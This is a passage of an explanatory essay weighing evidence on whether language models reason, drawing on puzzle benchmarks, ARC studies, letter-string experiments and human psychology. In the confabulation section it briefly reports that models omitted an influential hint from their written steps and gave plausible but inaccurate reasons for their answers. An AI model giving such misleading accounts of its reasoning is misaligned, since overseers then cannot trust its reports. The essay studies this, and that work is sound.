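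Neither study made changes with a predicted numerical answer. Setting a state to zero, or replacing it with one from an unrelated question, can show that the state affects the answer, but not whether it stands for 36. To test that, researchers would have to replace it with a state for 38 and see whether the answer changed to 33.

### How steps can be useful and replaceable

The experiments with dots show that a network can sometimes do without readable words, but they don't show that it can do without content. If the network adds a pair of codes at each dot, its internal states carry the sums it would otherwise have written down. What the dots mean makes no difference, but the internal states may still represent something, by the test researchers use for grammar and board positions.

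The problems also differ in that the pairs in 3SUM are independent, while in the lookup problems the model can't find Velto's rival until it has found Velto. If such a chain is too long for one forward pass, the model has to carry intermediate results in its text or in states like Coconut's.

The difference in training also matters. Pfau and colleagues built their training data to teach small networks to use dots, whereas Qwen3-4B learned from a large amount of human writing, which favours using the content of earlier lines. The dot results show what a network can learn to do without words, and the patches test how one model behaves when it has written them.

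A model can also use a step it doesn't need. For example, errors added after the commitment boundary changed some of gpt-oss-20b's answers. Similarly, in the egg problem, a model might answer 33 when its line contains 38, but 31 when a row of dots replaces the line.

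## Success on unfamiliar problems and the comparison with people

Experimenters can also change the problem instead of the model's steps. A pupil who can multiply can work out how many eggs are in 17 boxes of 23, but one who has only memorised "three twelves are thirty-six" will get stuck. Likewise, a model that has only learned responses to familiar strings of tokens should fail when the wording or structure of a problem changes, while one that has grasped how such problems work should still succeed.

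### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test should reveal. Millière and Buckner explain that a model can perform well without competence or poorly despite having it. It may do well because similar questions appeared in its training text, or because some shallow pattern happens to accompany the right answers. It may do badly for a reason unrelated to its ability, as a pupil who can multiply may run out of time.

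Unfamiliar problems are also hard to identify. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who accepts that models write new text but thinks they succeed only by interpolation, meaning that they handle cases similar to their training examples. The problem 17 × 23 − 5 may be a new string, but it resembles thousands of others. As with approximate retrieval, any success can count as interpolation unless the sceptic says in advance how close the resemblance must be. Outsiders can't measure the resemblance for most commercial models, because the companies don't publish the training data.

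Even very wide generalisation doesn't establish understanding. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Pavel Izmailov told Quanta Magazine that in the 1990s people found it hard to imagine brute-force search beating the world chess champion. A chess program can handle positions that nobody has ever played, so its moves can't all be memorised, but few people would say that it understands chess as Garry Kasparov did.

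### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They chose four puzzles that they could make gradually harder without changing the basic rules.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 8 discs need 255.
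- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long written steps, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without long steps did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. Just below that size, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although they were well under their token limit.

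The team then included a step-by-step solution procedure in the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Following a procedure should be easier than discovering one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This counts against the view that the models had grasped the structure of the puzzle, because the Hanoi procedure is the same for five discs as for ten.

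The errors were also irregular. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs but went wrong within 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, typically after four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because examples are scarce on the web. If so, familiarity would matter more than length, as the conditioned-response view predicts. But River Crossing also requires a search for a safe combination of passengers, while someone who knows the Hanoi recipe has almost nothing to work out at each move.

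### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, attributed the models' failures to the design of the experiments. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. Its most damaging finding was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. The team later dropped the unsolvable puzzles and pointed out that the models had already begun to fail at three pairs.

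Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full list of moves for only 12 or 13 discs. The Apple team removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs, but the collapse had started at seven or eight, well within the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early by choice, citing one that said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early may explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move was typically around the 40th of 255.

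Small slips might add up, however. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of writing T tokens without an error is

P(all correct) = pᵀ.

With p = 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens, this is about 37%, so a model could follow the recipe nearly perfectly and still fail a long puzzle. But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit Apple's figures well. A model whose first error came after 40 moves on average would finish the 31 moves for five discs less than half the time, but Claude almost always finished them. The Apple team also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, which removes random slips, but the collapse came slightly earlier.

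Lawsen's last objection was that models succeed when they can give the solution in another form. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This suggests that the models had learned the procedure, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably seen it in training. Both sides' results may be right, because the models could state the procedure but not reliably carry it out, much as a student can recite the rules of long division and still get lost partway through a problem.

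### One move at a time

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he gave no figures and said only that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati thinks the Apple study exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model's training has prepared it to follow, and that newer models have extended this limit unevenly. If GPT-5.5 now solves the four puzzles, that alone won't show which explanation is right, because developers have had a year to train on puzzles that the paper made famous. A new puzzle with an unfamiliar solution method would be a better test.

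The closest later experiment used models older than GPT-5.5. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave each model the recipe and asked for one move per request, showing it only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less at every move, with up to 12 discs. On Checker Jumping, it got nearly every move right but failed more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 also had such hard moves, on larger boards, and the hard moves mostly differed between models. Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because the model kept making the same mistake.

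The same procedure covers every move, so a system that simply applied it wouldn't have its own set of difficult positions. In Shea's terms, the models' responses seem to be partly content-specific. But the models could make the difficult moves. When Pushkin and Abbé let o4-mini write out eight moves ahead and compared several attempts, it solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side (195 moves) instead of 11 (143 moves). The point at which a model's performance collapses therefore depends a good deal on how experimenters pose the problem, and is a poor measure of the best the model can do.

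Current models also do much better at Blocks World than GPT-4 did in Kambhampati's tests. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeed at such puzzles. In their written steps, the models list the blocks on top of each block they need and deal with them in order. The steps grow in proportion to the length of the plan. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the models carry out an algorithm one step at a time. The proportional growth fits that view, but reading the steps can't show whether the models used them.

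### Letter strings in new combinations

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows which problems are unfamiliar to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

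The models got every string exactly right on combinations from training. But models trained on three of the four possible combinations got only 0.01% right on the fourth, which used the same operations. When asked to replace the letters twice, which should turn ABCD into NOPQ and back into ABCD, a model would write NOPQ correctly and then move the first letter to the end, as in a combination from its training. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed with three or five letters, and tried to add or drop letters to get back to four.

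A person who had learned the two operations separately could combine them in any order, so these models hadn't learned them separately. This is good evidence that training on correct steps needn't produce a general method, even when the steps look like one. However, three combinations of two operations give a learner little reason to treat the operations as separate. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on chains of variables did learn a general method, from far more varied examples. The letter models also learned the missing combination quickly when the team included it in about 15 of every 100,000 examples in further training.

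In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only to replace the letters and then move the first one to the end, and tested it on the reverse order. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, which they treat as a sign of unfaithful steps and pattern matching. The result is less damaging than that suggests, because both orders give the same answer. From ABCD, one route goes through NOPQ and the other through BCDA, and both end at OPQN. The model did not follow the instructed order, but the intermediate string it wrote may accurately record how it reached the answer.

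The team also offers a theorem. In simplified form, it says that

error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2 × B × D + a term that shrinks with more data,

where B is the largest possible error on a problem and D measures how far the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). This is an upper limit, so it allows errors to grow with unfamiliarity but doesn't say that they will. Once D reaches ½, the limit is at least B, which no error can exceed anyway. It would also hold for a learner that understood everything.

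The researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two open models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the letter task. They acknowledge that the effects of unfamiliarity may be harder to see in ordinary language, which is much richer than letter strings.

### Right grids from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the Santa Fe Institute study, looked at successes instead of failures. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study asked three reasoning models to state the rule as well as solve the puzzle.

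When the models read the grids as tables of numbers, OpenAI's o3 got about 76% right, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on a feature the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. The rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

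The comparison with people isn't quite even. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. People given tables of numbers might also notice patterns in the numbers, though Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested this. Either way, they are right that a high score on the numerical version doesn't show that a model uses the abstractions people use.

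These results don't show that the models were merely giving conditioned responses. Gemini's rule is general enough to apply to grids it had never seen, and in over 90% of the cases that the researchers checked, the models' grids matched their stated rules. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models and people pick out different features than that models don't infer. With pictures, the scores understated the models' ability rather than overstating it. Using software tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

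A test with more grids per puzzle can expose a rule that works only by luck. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. So models often succeed on some grids and fail on others that follow the same rule. They may have inferred a rule that only partly works, or inferred the right one and made mistakes drawing a large grid. Still, if a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. Its correct answers must therefore be concentrated in certain puzzles, as they would be if it had found a reliable rule for those puzzles.

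The networks' internal representations of the puzzles clustered by what the solver has to do to the objects, such as recolour, remove or move them, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. Mondorf and colleagues take this to suggest that models form stable abstractions of these operations. Like a successful probe, the clusters show only that the networks contain information about the operations.

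### New mathematics and ARC scores

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model was the first to solve it, in May 2026. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model solved it within its own chain of thought, without software such as Lean, which checks proofs line by line. Other recent successes involved more help. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean.

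The solution rules out any account on which models can only repeat problems and answers they have seen, but it shows much less about how the model reached the solution. OpenAI published a summary of the steps that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models, so nobody outside the company can test whether the original steps contributed to the solution or had the meaning they appeared to have. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, so a valid proof is weak evidence about its author's thinking. A single success also doesn't show how often the model fails on problems of similar difficulty.

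Scores on the original ARC puzzles have also risen quickly. According to Beger and colleagues, the best entry in the 2024 contest scored about 54%, and an early version of o3 then scored 88% on a different hidden set. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

The test puzzles weren't public, so memorized answers are a poor explanation for the models' scores, though developers can train on similar puzzles. Scores don't show which rules a model used, so the Santa Fe researchers had to investigate that separately for o3. In preliminary experiments on ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, they also found signs that models are overfitted to the usual way of writing the grids as numbers, so some of the models' success may not carry over to the same puzzles in another notation.

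### Whether people would pass

The Apple study didn't test people. Many people who know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake when writing out 255 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason. Millière and Buckner describe this comparison with people as a common reply to evidence of models' mistakes. The research on logic gives that reply the most support.

In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. Two of the arguments were:

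- No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.
- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first argument is valid and the second isn't, but the second has the more believable conclusion. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 71% of the time, compared with 56% for valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this a content effect, because an argument's content influences a judgment that should depend only on its form.

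Peter Wason's selection task also shows a content effect. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and usually fewer than one person in ten gets it right. When the cards show drinks and ages instead, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people choose correctly.

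Language models show similar effects. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues tested models on syllogisms, the selection task and simple questions about what follows from a sentence. The models were more accurate when the content agreed with the logic. When the two conflicted, the models' errors were biased in the same direction as people's. The models were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

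Most human reasoning is sensitive to content, so this sensitivity doesn't rule out reasoning. According to Shea, it arises because human concepts support both quick responses to particular content and general rules, and either can determine the answer. So a model that accepts the argument about cigarettes may still have a general method for syllogisms, just as a person may.

### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

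People are also often wrong about why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

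Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a choice often don't observe its cause. They apply a common-sense theory of what usually leads to such choices, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as the people in it. Much like the shoppers, the language models that left a professor's hint out of their written steps gave plausible reasons for a choice that something else had influenced.

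In a later experiment, people justified choices they hadn't made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

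These findings defeat the argument that a model's false account of its answer proves there was no reasoning behind it, but they don't make the models' accounts any more reliable. They also concern explanations that people gave after choosing, so the closest comparison is a model that has answered 31 and then has to explain how it got there. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are much more reliable when they think aloud while solving a problem than when they explain themselves later. A model's written steps also come before its answer, but that doesn't make them equivalent to thinking aloud, because the model may have reached the answer before writing them.

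### Whether shared failures show shared capacities

Language models might reproduce the pattern of human mistakes without whatever produces it in people, although some of their defenders argue that if models make the mistakes people make, they probably reason as people do. A teacher who finds the same odd mistake in two exam papers suspects that one pupil copied from the other. Models might likewise copy human mistakes, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains people's errors as well as their sound arguments.

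We would also expect content effects from a system with no general method. If a model judged only how familiar a conclusion sounds, it would accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. People, however, also respond to validity. In the 1983 study, they accepted 89% of valid arguments and 71% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 56% and 10% when the conclusions were unbelievable. The sign of reasoning is a higher acceptance rate for valid arguments than for invalid ones with equally believable conclusions, which the errors alone don't show.

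People don't share all of the models' failures. Millière and Buckner note that models capable of advanced mathematics can still fail on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. People looking at the picture wouldn't think of the rule that sorted shapes by the code numbers of their colours. The unshared failures suggest that a model reaches some of its answers differently from people, though neither kind of failure shows whether it can reason.

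Evidence about mechanisms is more useful here. The syllogism circuit that Kim and colleagues found in language models implements a general method that stored knowledge can override, which is close to Shea's account of people. Experimenters could also test whether a model has copied its mistakes from human writers. They could train it on invented facts, such as that all daxes are poisonous, and then give it syllogisms about daxes. No human writer has made a logical mistake because of a belief about daxes, so the model would have no such mistakes to copy. If the invented facts led the model into errors, but it still accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, it would have a method that belief interferes with, as people do.
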